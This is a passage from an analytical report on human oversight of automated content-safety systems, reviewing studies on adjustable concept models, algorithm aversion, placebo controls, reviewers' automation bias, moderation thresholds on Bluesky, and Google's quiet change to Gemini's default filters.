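A weaker form of the worry remains, because training on labels rewards a concept for becoming active on the right passages even if other parts of the model produce most of the behaviour. The language model that Sun and colleagues built had this fault when its unnamed neurons could carry the same information. A direct test for Steerling-8B would be to run the same prompts once with a named concept removed and once with the unnamed concepts removed, and see which removal makes the behaviour disappear.

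## Do people make better decisions when they can adjust concepts?

In most experiments on corrections, software supplied the true value of each concept. But a moderator has to notice that a concept is wrong, work out what it should be and change it. In a study of 705 people, those who could adjust concepts themselves were hardly more accurate than those who could only look at them. Other researchers have found that people rely more readily on a system they can adjust, even though their adjustments often make its answers worse.

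### Sorting emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two online experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species each photograph showed. Everyone judged ten items without learning whether their answers were right, and the five most accurate people in each group earned a £5 bonus.

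A concept bottleneck model did the same task with six concepts. For emails, "time pressure" and "problem alert" counted towards fraud, while "operational tone" counted towards legitimacy. For birds, the concepts were visible features such as a striped chest or a white throat. One group worked without help, and a second saw only the model's answer. A third group also saw which concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could switch those concepts on or off and watch the answer update. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of the ten items each person saw.

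| Support | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Model alone, for comparison | 80% | 80% |

On emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three did not differ significantly. On birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, and neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the answer. Letting people adjust the concepts, rather than only see them, added nothing on emails and one percentage point on birds.

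The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people who took part in the bird experiment, mostly for failing attention checks, and about two-thirds of those who failed had been working unaided. The people who remained in the unaided group may have been unusually careful, in which case the table understates how much the model helped.

A deployer would care most about the items the model got wrong, because a human is there to catch them. On emails, people who saw the concepts judged 68% of these items correctly, while people who saw only the model's answer judged 55% correctly. The concepts apparently gave people grounds to doubt the answer.

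The pattern was different for the bird photographs. On those the model got wrong, people with adjustable concepts were right 60% of the time and accepted the model's answer the other 40%. The published averages imply that unaided people were right about 69% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer and 50% for those who saw concepts they couldn't change. Rounding could shift the implied figures by four or five points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. If the differences are real, the model's mistakes led people into errors they wouldn't have made alone, and letting people adjust the concepts prevented about half of those errors.

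### Who used the controls

Of the people who could adjust concepts, 36% never did so on emails and 35% never did so on birds. The others were more likely to change a concept the model had got wrong than one it had got right. Including those who never adjusted any, people changed 22% of the wrong email concepts and 9% of the right ones. On birds, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones.

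Those rates imply that people who clicked at least once changed about a third of the wrong email concepts and half of the wrong bird concepts. They left the rest unchanged even though they had only six concepts to check and could earn a bonus.

The 9% of correct concepts that people changed may also matter more than the 22% of wrong ones they fixed, because a model usually gets more concepts right than wrong. Each person saw 60 concepts across ten emails. If ten were wrong, the average person would fix about two and alter four or five that were already right. At these rates, most changes to emails would be to correct concepts unless at least 29% of the concepts were wrong. For birds, the figure is 13%. Some changes were probably experiments, since the instructions invited people to click a concept to see whether the answer changed, and a second click restored the original value.

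Changing concepts made no detectable difference to accuracy on emails. People were right on 82% of the emails where they changed something and 83% of those where they didn't. On bird photographs, the figures were 88% and 79%, a significant difference. But people chose when to intervene, and they may have done so on the photographs with the clearest markings.

Bogani and colleagues then excluded everyone who had ignored the controls. This didn't significantly change the email results, but on birds it raised accuracy with adjustable concepts from 83% to 86%. That was significantly, if barely, better than the 79% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). Most of the improvement came on photographs that the model got wrong, where accuracy rose from 60% to 65%.

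This is the main evidence that the controls themselves help, but self-selection weakens it. People who use the controls are probably more attentive. Excluding those who ignored them also makes the comparison uneven, because the answer-only group had no controls and so kept its inattentive members. Bogani and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the gain but doubt it explains all of it, because the same exclusion made no comparable difference on emails. That is reasonable, but extra attention may help more on birds, where someone who looks closely at the chest can often find the answer. A fairer experiment would randomly require some people to check every concept.

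The 83% figure is more useful to a deployer deciding whether to buy such a system, because some of the deployer's staff will also ignore the controls.

### Why vague concepts make poor controls

Bogani and colleagues had expected the email concepts to be harder to use because they are more subjective. When two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts in each item, they agreed on 90% of the bird labels but only 74% of the email labels.

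Suppose an email asks the reader to confirm an address by Friday. One reviewer sees time pressure and another sees a routine deadline. Suppose also that the model learned from labels that counted only threats and urgent demands as time pressure, and that it weights the concept heavily towards fraud. A reviewer who switches on "time pressure" for the Friday deadline has used the words correctly, but she pushes the model's prediction much further towards fraud than she meant to. A concept such as "striped chest" is much less open to this kind of misunderstanding. The control also has only two settings, so one click sets the concept to its maximum or minimum value, even if the model had detected it only faintly.

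Many safety concepts are open to interpretation, more like time pressure than a striped chest. Whether a message is harassment or a threat depends on who is speaking to whom, what they said before and how seriously the reader takes it. A safety team could reduce disagreement among its moderators by writing definitions and worked examples, but the moderators would then have to remember each definition as they clicked.

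The experiments don't isolate vagueness, however, because the two tasks differed in other ways. People know emails better than sparrows, so they had less reason to consult the model. They gave the highest possible confidence rating to 25% of email judgments but only 12% of bird judgments.

The email model was also bad at detecting some of its concepts. In a test on 1,000 emails, it found 94% of those with time pressure, but only 24% of those that asked for a reply and 7% of those that asked the reader to open an attachment. A request to open an attachment is not vague, so the more likely problem is that fewer than 5% of the training emails contained one, which gave the model few examples to learn from. The same problem can affect safety concepts, which can be rare as well as vague.

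Correcting every concept on every email to match its label would also have barely improved the email model's answers. The model classified 92.3% of the test emails correctly with its own flawed concept scores, and about 93% when the researchers gave it the labelled value of every concept instead. A deployer can run the same check before training moderators to use concept controls. If labelled concepts don't improve the decisions, the moderators' time is better spent on the decisions themselves.

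Adjustable concepts may still help by making people less likely to reject a correct answer because of wrong concepts shown beside it. In the bird experiment, people who could see the concepts but not change them became less likely to follow a correct answer as the number of wrong concepts rose. Among people who could change them, wrong concepts made almost no difference. The effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a proper test.

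### Clinicians and blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier pair of experiments that tested experts as well as the general public. The experts were 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each judged whether each of ten photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They were given a second opinion from a model that was right on seven of the ten, along with concepts such as "plaque" and "scale" that they could adjust with sliders.

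Seven of the 12 clinicians used the sliders to adjust concepts, making 93 adjustments in total. Only 14 of these changed the model's answer. Clinicians who adjusted concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, but the group was too small for this difference to be meaningful.

Clinicians agreed with the model about 82% of the time when they made no adjustments, and with its original answer 66% of the time when they did. Furby and colleagues interpret the 82% as a sign of over-trust, because the model was only 70% accurate.

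Clinicians may have over-trusted the model when they didn't adjust concepts. But the model's 70% accuracy is for all ten photographs, and clinicians may have adjusted concepts when it looked wrong. The published figures imply that they did so in about 32 of their 120 judgments. The model was wrong in 36 of the 120. If half of those 36 were among the adjusted cases, the model was right in about 80% of the rest, and agreeing with it 82% of the time in those cases would be sensible. To show over-trust, the researchers would need to report how often clinicians accepted the model's wrong answers.

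In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that recommended moves. Some had a model that chose the best move 98.9% of the time, and others had one that chose it 81.3% of the time. Half of the players could adjust their model's concepts, such as the total value of their cards, and 23 of those 52 did.

Players agreed with the model on 87% of the moves where they had adjusted concepts, and on 77% of the others. The 87% counts a match with any answer the model gave during the move, before or after the adjustment. Players matched its original answer on only 77% of those same moves, the same rate as on the others, so the higher agreement doesn't necessarily show growing trust. A player who moves the sliders until the model recommends what she already had in mind will agree with it without trusting it any more than before.

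Adjusting concepts didn't significantly improve the players' choices. In the groups that had concepts and sliders but no other aids, players who adjusted the weaker model's concepts did better than those who left them unchanged (84% of moves correct against 76%). With the stronger model, players who adjusted concepts did slightly worse (84% against 87%). Showing people the concepts significantly improved their choices compared with showing only the recommended move. The bird experiment also suggests that seeing concepts matters more than adjusting them. All of the groups with the stronger model would have done better by following every recommendation.

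Clinicians who corrected concept scores with the sliders often improved the scores without improving the model's diagnoses. The corrected scores were generally at least as accurate as the originals, but the diagnoses mostly stayed as good or got worse. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model relied on different concepts from the ones people considered important. Leakage could have the same effect, because an accurate correction can remove information the model was using.

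These experiments were small. Each blackjack group had 13 people, and the subgroups that used the sliders were even smaller. Bogani and colleagues add that blackjack is an odd test for concept models, and that the sliders offered intermediate values for yes-or-no facts, such as whether the dealer's cards were worth ten. They also point out that every clinician had adjustable concepts, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the adjustments, the concepts and the model's answer. Neither experiment had a group that worked entirely without AI, although each blackjack player played one game unaided.

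### Why people rely on what they can adjust

A deployer might value a control because people are more willing to use a system they can overrule a little, whether or not doing so improves accuracy. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in three experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. People predicted how high-school students had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each student, and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

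In the first experiment, about three-quarters of the 288 people had to choose between using the model for their 20 predictions and making their own. 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could change each prediction by up to ten percentiles.

People were more likely to choose a model they could adjust, but how much they could adjust it hardly mattered. In the second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust it. The share rose to 71% when they could change its predictions by up to ten percentiles, 71% with a limit of five and 68% with a limit of two. Even a change of two percentiles does very little to a prediction that is typically off by 17.5.

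The effect of adjustments on accuracy depends on what people would otherwise have done. People who couldn't adjust the model often abandoned it for their own much worse guesses, so allowing small adjustments improved the results. At the start of the third experiment, everyone had to use the model in some form, and people who could change its predictions freely did worse than people who couldn't change them. When changes were limited to ten percentiles, the loss of accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

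The same logic applies to safety filters. A slider with a narrow range might keep some protection in place at a newsroom that would otherwise switch the filter off, but a newsroom that would have kept the provider's setting could use the slider to choose a worse one. The narrow range is useful in both cases, and the second experiment suggests that deployers might accept it with little complaint.

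In the third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model's predictions were also more satisfied, and rated the model more highly relative to themselves, than people who had not. For the next round, 30% of them chose to use the model's predictions unchanged, compared with 12% of the others. Dietvorst and colleagues note that the people who couldn't adjust the model had made no predictions of their own and so had no feedback on how badly they would have done, which may explain part of the difference.

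In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly demand for rental bikes. Being able to adjust the model's forecast again made people more willing to use it. Half of the participants also saw graphs of how the model used each factor, such as temperature or time of day, but the graphs had no significant effect on their willingness. If the same is true of safety controls, a provider could win deployers over with a slider without explaining what it does. Of the 68 people who outperformed the model, 67 had seen its forecasts, so some people can improve on a model by working with it.

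In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people the same task of predicting maths scores, with a choice between advice from a model and equally accurate advice from another person. When people had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the advice raised that share by seven percentage points and their confidence in their predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

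People were also less likely to adjust advice that was badly wrong than advice that was slightly wrong, and when they did adjust bad advice, they tended to change it less. A plausible reason is that they had no information beyond what the model had. If a student's profile led to bad advice from the model, it probably also misled the person reading it. A moderator who sees only the text given to a safety classifier is in a similar position. She can correct the classifier when it flags a chess joke as a threat, but she may miss a coded threat that it also missed.

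Bogani and colleagues found a slight effect in the other direction. People who had used the concept controls gave the model lower ratings on whether it could outperform a novice than people who had seen only its answer. This was one of eight questions about trust, and the difference appeared only after the researchers excluded people who never clicked. But it makes sense that people would trust a model less when a control reveals its mistakes, and more when a control only lets them nudge the result.

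### Settings that do nothing

If people like having control for its own sake, they may be satisfied with a setting that doesn't work. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues tested settings for a social media feed, including a slider that supposedly filtered posts by popularity but shuffled them at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

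A later experiment found a much weaker effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues gave 762 people a feed with a working slider, a fake slider, another button or no control. The original fake slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new experiment, the largest difference between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points. A follow-up with 123 people using their own Twitter feeds also found only small differences.

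Hsu and colleagues suggest that the first slider may have been more useful than it seemed. The original experiment showed ten posts at a time, so moving the slider, even at random, gave people new posts to read. The new feed scrolled endlessly, so people could find new posts without using the slider.

In the main experiment, fewer than a third of the people given a slider used it, and only they seemed to become slightly more satisfied. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance that someone would report feeling in control from 8% to 12%. So the evidence for a strong placebo effect is weak, although people who expect a control to work and then try it may experience a small one.

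Placebo safety settings might be more convincing than placebo feed settings, because a deployer has fewer ways to notice that they don't work. Someone who asks for popular posts can see how many likes each one has. When Shukla and colleagues turned up Twitch's AutoMod, it caught hardly any more insinuating messages, but a streamer who turned it up would have had no list of the messages it missed. If streamers react as Vaccaro's participants did, some will conclude they chose the wrong level and turn it up again, which would block more harmless speech.

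Finer controls can also encourage people to take more risks. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people shared more information when they had more detailed control over who could see it. Similarly, a deployer with a dozen concept sliders might feel safe enough to enter a market or release a feature that it would have avoided with a single switch. The study was about people's own privacy, so this is only an analogy, but a provider could test for the effect by comparing what deployers build before and after they receive finer controls.

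### Choosing a setting for every message

None of these experiments asked people to choose a standing setting for a safety filter. Bogani's participants, for example, corrected one email or photograph at a time, with the item in front of them.

Some research on other kinds of system comes closer to answering this question. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* compared letting people change an algorithm's results with letting them influence its design. People were considerably more willing to use the algorithm when they could change its results, but influence over its design had only a limited effect. A standing setting is more like influence over design, so it may do less to make people willing to use a system than the right to overrule individual decisions. It might also produce less unearned confidence.

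Business forecasters often choose a statistical model and its parameters themselves, which is much like choosing a standing setting. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that letting them do so can make them more satisfied and less inclined to adjust the forecasts afterwards. They are often good at avoiding the worst models, though they don't always find the best one. Deployers with the same skill might avoid disastrous thresholds even if they rarely find ideal ones. But forecasters eventually see actual sales, while deployers don't learn how many harmful messages their filters missed unless someone looks for them.

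Furby and colleagues describe another encouraging case, a system that recommended documents based on concepts. People who edited those concepts improved the accuracy of their recommendations by 20% to 47%. But each person knew best what they wanted to read, an advantage that a safety team lacks. A deployer setting the strength of the "threat" concept is choosing for users whose tolerance it may not know and who may disagree with one another.

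A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give several safety teams the same filter and the same month of past traffic, and ask each team to choose its settings. Half the teams would see only the usual counts of flags and complaints, while the rest would also see a sample of the messages each setting let through. The researchers would then apply every team's settings to a new month of labelled messages and count the missed harms and wrongful blocks. They could also ask the teams to predict both numbers beforehand, to find out whether the people who felt most in control knew best what their settings would do.

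## How often do human reviewers catch what an automated safeguard gets wrong?

Moderators today usually uphold or reverse a filter's decision to flag or block an item, which is a simpler job than adjusting concepts. Experiments on this kind of review suggest that people catch most obvious errors but far fewer that require knowledge of the rules to spot. Reviewers can't catch errors on items that the threshold keeps out of their queue.

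### Wrong flags and missing flags

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission and omission, as Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stuck on Suggestions*. A person makes a commission error by adopting a wrong output without examining it, such as when a moderator upholds an automated block on a harmless joke. An omission error is overlooking a problem that the system failed to flag, such as when a moderator assumes that a post containing a threat is fine because it has no flag.

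A moderator who sees only flagged posts can't catch a threat that scored below the threshold, however careful she is. "Overlooking" is the wrong word for this because it implies that she could have looked. The word would fit a pilot who misses a problem when a warning light stays dark, since he can still read the other instruments.

The experiments that follow mostly measure commission errors, because the researchers showed participants every item. The results show how well people review what they see, but a deployer needs to know more than that.

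### Slips and broken rules

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers in the US to check figures taken from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables, each with one value "according to the AI", and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value.

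People judged about two-thirds of the seven correctly. Someone who rejected every value without reading the tables would have scored 57%.

People caught some types of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of simple slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values copied from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of values that were in the right place but broke the task's definitions, even though those definitions were at the bottom of every screen.

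Many mistakes in moderation are of this last type. A filter rarely misreads a word, but it may apply the wrong rule to a quotation, a joke or a medical question. Moderation rules are also much longer than the few lines Beck's participants had. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) count about 3,000 words in Bluesky's moderation policy and 26,000 in Meta's. Professional moderators know their policies far better than Beck's participants knew emissions accounting, so they should do better than 31%, but the experiment can't show by how much.

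Half of the participants also had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one, which made them reject fewer values. They let more errors through but rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the participants.

If moderators have to write a reason for reversing a block but not for upholding one, they may leave more wrongful blocks in place. If they have to write a reason only for upholding a block, they may release harmful posts more often. Either rule could leave the team's overall accuracy unchanged, but the team might care a great deal about which errors increase.

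Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants also didn't clearly improve people's work. Whether the AI's first three values were all right or all wrong made no clear difference either, so a short run of early errors didn't seem to make people more careful.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. Beck and colleagues call attitude the strongest predictor of performance. But they didn't assign attitudes at random, so making a trusting reviewer more sceptical might not improve their performance.

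### When people think the mistake came from an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether professionals treat an AI's mistake differently from a colleague's. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of its five answers were right, and asked what mark it deserved. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh, while the others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark.

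They then measured how far the teacher's own mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| Mark shown | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.94 | 1.82 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought an AI had made it. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, compared with about 14% in the table's unadjusted averages. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

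The label mattered less than the wrong mark itself. Even when teachers thought a colleague had marked the work too harshly, their own marks were on average 1.39 points out, almost half of the original error, although the list had practically given them the answer. Their marks were further out when the original mark was too lenient, whichever label they saw. Some may have been reluctant to give a student 2 out of 10.

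A harsh mark is somewhat like a wrongful block, and a lenient mark is somewhat like a missed harm. If the comparison holds, moderators would be slower to reverse an AI's wrongful block than a colleague's, and might leave much of a lenient error in place whether an AI or a colleague made it. But a mark can be partly corrected, whereas a moderator usually has to either allow a post or remove it.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they thought it was competent, but their evidence for this is mixed. Teachers who rated the AI's ability more highly did leave more of its error uncorrected, yet teachers generally rated its ability below a colleague's. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. A deployer shouldn't assume that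 its most technically confident staff will be its best reviewers.

### Following good and bad advice alike

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, European Commission researchers Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would resist an AI that discriminates. For each of 12 pairs of applicants, the professionals chose one to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

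About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no detectable difference to how often people followed each AI. But they didn't follow either one much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time.

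Even this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Those without an AI tended to favour women, those with the fair AI showed no preference, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that people were equally likely to follow fair and unfair advice, but it leaves out how little they followed either kind. Someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that people obeyed the advice blindly.

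How often reviewers overrule the system is a poor measure of oversight. Reviewers help only if they overrule it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. In the Commission's experiment, people often overruled the AI, but its bias still affected the results.

Overruling a system can also make decisions worse. An interview from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which human fact-checkers could see an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers were less accurate than the AI alone would have been, because their disagreements with it introduced more errors than they corrected.

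### When wrong advice overturns a right answer

None of these results show how often someone would have been right without the AI. To find out, Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images twice. The experts worked unaided the first time and saw an AI's estimates the second time, at least two weeks later. In each round, they judged half of the images under time pressure.

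The AI made the experts more accurate overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong advice. The researchers note that earlier studies in other areas of medicine found rates of 6% to 11%.

The 7% figure depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how readily people defer to it. If the AI were never wrong, the figure would be zero even if everyone followed it blindly. A deployer therefore can't apply the 7% to a filter with a different error rate. Some experts might also have changed their answers on a second look without any advice, but the study included no second unaided round to measure this.

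Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were short of time. More experienced experts relied on it less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided answers. A moderation team that measured only its reviewers' error rate could miss this, because hurried reviewers might make worse mistakes without making more of them.

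### Why some studies find no automation bias

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) count nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, though the count is rough because one of the nine appears twice in their list. Many of the studies that found the bias paid online workers to do tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Others gave people with relevant expertise an unfamiliar task. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent.

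Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the measured bias comes from people who have little reason to check carefully. This is plausible but doesn't fit every result. Beck's participants were online workers, and offering them a bonus made no difference. They also caught most of the simple slips, so they were clearly reading the tables. Their trouble with the definitions seems to come more from a lack of knowledge than of effort.

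Expertise probably reduces automation bias without removing it. The pathologists in Rosbach's study and the teachers in Goulas's were doing something close to their own jobs, and wrong outputs still influenced them, though neither group was making real decisions about patients or students.

The survey also found that people rely more on an AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. A moderator reviewing a queue of flagged posts is always in that position, because she knows before reading each post that the filter flagged it.

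### What working moderators do

Social media companies publish figures on the violations they detect but not on how well their moderators perform, according to *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024). In that study, professional moderators judged posts with and without explanations of the possible violation. Explanations that highlighted the harmful parts of a post and gave the reason made experienced moderators 1.34 seconds faster per post, with no loss of accuracy. However, accuracy can stay the same while people accept more wrong flags and fewer wrong passes, or the reverse.

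*Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderators relied too much on algorithmic suggestions, so that their judgments closely matched the AI's.

*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) examined ten reader comments from the news site AOL, chosen as typical examples of five types of violation, such as hate speech and doxxing (revealing someone's private information). An automated system there either publishes a comment and sends it to a professional moderator to check, or holds it until a moderator approves it. The moderators disagreed with the system on four of the ten comments, blocking three that it had published and releasing one that it had held.

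Ten hand-picked comments can't give a reliable error rate, but they do show moderators catching three that AOL's automated system had let through. The moderators saw those three only because the system sent them comments it had already published, as well as those it had held.

The moderators weren't necessarily right in all four cases, either. In Barnoy's data, 863 registered users judged the same comments, and most of them would have left up all three that the moderators blocked. Moderation differs from marking or pathology because people can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is hateful, whereas a table of emissions has a correct value. A moderator who reverses a filter's decision may have caught an error or may be applying a different standard.

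Some findings from teachers, clinicians and online workers probably still apply to moderators. Moderators are likely to miss more errors that they must apply a rule to find than errors they can see at a glance, and to rely more on the filter when short of time. The percentages are much less likely to apply. Every mark that Goulas's teachers saw was wrong, as were four of the seven values on which Beck scored people. Real queues contain a different mix of right and wrong decisions, and moderators handle far more items.

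### How the threshold limits what reviewers can catch

The share of harmful items that a filter and its reviewers stop together is

*s* × *c*,

where *s* is the share of harmful items that the threshold sends to reviewers, and *c* is the share of those that the reviewers recognise as harmful. (This assumes that the filter removes nothing without a review.) If the threshold sends 60% of harmful posts and reviewers recognise 90% of them, the two together stop 54%. Perfect reviewers would raise that only to 60%. Loosening the threshold lowers *s*, and no amount of training for the reviewers can bring it back up.

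The change wouldn't show up in the reviewers' own results. As in the invented forum, a looser threshold leaves a queue in which a larger share of the flags are correct, so even a moderator who upholds every flag without reading the content will be right more often.

A stricter threshold raises *s* but also adds false alarms, which could lower *c*. *Power Echoes* notes that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgment. Ziadeh and Knoche write that people who tire of searching through text or images may look only at what the AI has highlighted. A moderator who does this with a long post could judge only the flagged sentence and miss a threat two paragraphs later.

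### What turned up outside the flagged pile on Bluesky

The Bluesky audit described earlier found that the network's moderation service caught only about 22% of harmful posts. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of 1,000 randomly drawn posts unsafe, while the service had flagged 0.6%. With a sample this small, the true share of unsafe posts could plausibly be between about 2% and 4%.

This doesn't independently confirm the audit, because the two teams overlap and their matching figures suggest they used the same readings. The readers judged each post without seeing the surrounding conversation.

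Bluesky already had human moderators, but they didn't prevent the gap. They assigned the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats, and software assigned the other six of the nine main labels, such as those for nudity and self-harm.

The researchers also read 1,000 unflagged posts that closely resembled ones the service had moderated, and judged 34.6% of them unsafe, almost 13 times the rate in a random sample. These lookalikes are therefore more useful for learning what kinds of post a filter misses. Estimating how many it misses overall requires a random sample, because the lookalikes leave out harmful posts that look nothing like earlier ones.

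### How much reading a stricter filter creates

Majumdar and colleagues also ran several AI models on the random posts. The comparison shows what reviewers would have to read to see more of the harm, though it isn't the same as moving one threshold, because the models differ in quality as well as strictness. The service's figures come from the posts used in this comparison, of which it flagged 0.3%.

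| System | Flags per 1,000 posts | Share of flags that are right | Share of unsafe posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's service | 3 | 100% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5, shown past decisions | 30 | 53% | 67% |
| Llama Guard 4, given Bluesky's policy | 75 | 16% | 50% |
| Shieldstral, given Bluesky's policy | 342 | 7% | 96% |

Bluesky's service flagged very few posts, but all of its flags were correct. Shieldstral, a safety filter related to Mistral's general models, caught nearly everything it should have, but it flagged more than a third of all posts, and 93% of its flags were wrong.

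If moderators reviewed Gemini's flags and recognised every unsafe post among them, they would stop 67% of the harm. With Shieldstral's flags, they could do as well by recognising only 70% of the flagged unsafe posts, because 0.96 × 0.70 is about 0.67. A strict filter can therefore lead to fewer missed harms even when moderators make many errors.

But moderators would have to read more than 11 times as many posts with Shieldstral as with Gemini, and nearly all of the extra posts would be harmless. If moderators upheld one in 20 false alarms, they would remove about 16 harmless posts per 1,000 with Shieldstral and fewer than one with Gemini. Sixteen is a lot when only about 24 posts per 1,000 were unsafe. The more a team relies on moderators to correct a strict filter's mistakes, the more it needs to know how often they uphold false alarms.

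A better filter can ease this trade-off. Llama Guard 4 flagged two and a half times as many posts as Gemini but caught fewer of the unsafe ones. The Hertie School's *Human-AI collaboration could improve the protection of social media users* reports research finding that Twitter removed only about 20% of hate speech under the 2022 rules, and that AI working with small teams of moderators could have removed more than 80%.

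A deployer could also use a second model to search the posts that its filter passed. Running Gemini 3.5 with written instructions on all 4,000 posts in the researchers' collection cost between $26 and $49, depending on how much of the policy they gave it. With the full policy, it found 87% of the unsafe lookalikes and 67% of the unsafe random posts. A second model would therefore find many missed harms at low cost, but moderators who read only the posts it flagged would not see the other third of the unsafe random posts.

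## Have safety thresholds been changed without people noticing?

Reviewers and users both depend on thresholds that others can change. In October 2023, Meta made its comment filters far stricter for people in the Palestinian territories, and the public learned of it from internal documents. Google announced in September 2024 that its newest models would stop filtering by default, but it left this out of its release notes and kept the old default on its help page for months. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would loosen its thresholds, and it has since published figures on the results.

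### Google turns its default filters off

At the time of Gemini 1.5, the Gemini API's adjustable filters by default blocked anything that the classifier rated at least moderately likely to be harmful. On its help page, Google told users of AI Studio, its web tool for trying out the models, that they could adjust the filters but "cannot turn them off". Developers who wrote their own code could already choose "block none".

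The default changed on 24 September 2024, when Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) announced two new versions of Gemini 1.5 in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*. They wrote that the filters would "not be applied by default", so that developers could choose what suited them. The post listed the change near the top, below a price cut and faster output. Simon Willison, a developer who blogs about language models, noticed it and called it "a welcome change".

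A developer who followed only the release notes would have missed the new default. In the notes for the same day, Google listed the new models, a new filter for election-related queries and two minor parameters, but not the change to the default. On 21 November, Google pointed the name "gemini-1.5-flash" to the new version of that model. An application that used this name and left the safety settings alone would presumably have gone from moderate filtering to none, without anyone editing its code. The help page's sample code used the name and set levels only for hate speech and harassment, so deployers who had copied it would have kept those two filters and lost the ones for sexual and dangerous content. In the November entry, Google warned about a change to a sampling parameter but didn't mention filters.

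Google took even longer to bring the help page up to date. A later version, which must date from February 2025 or after given the models it names, contradicts itself. Google gave the default as blocking "medium or higher" in one paragraph and as "block none" for newer models in another. Google also still told AI Studio users that they couldn't turn the filters off, although a table on the same page listed an "off" setting for AI Studio. On the current page, Google gives the default as off and attributes this to the model's "inherent safety".

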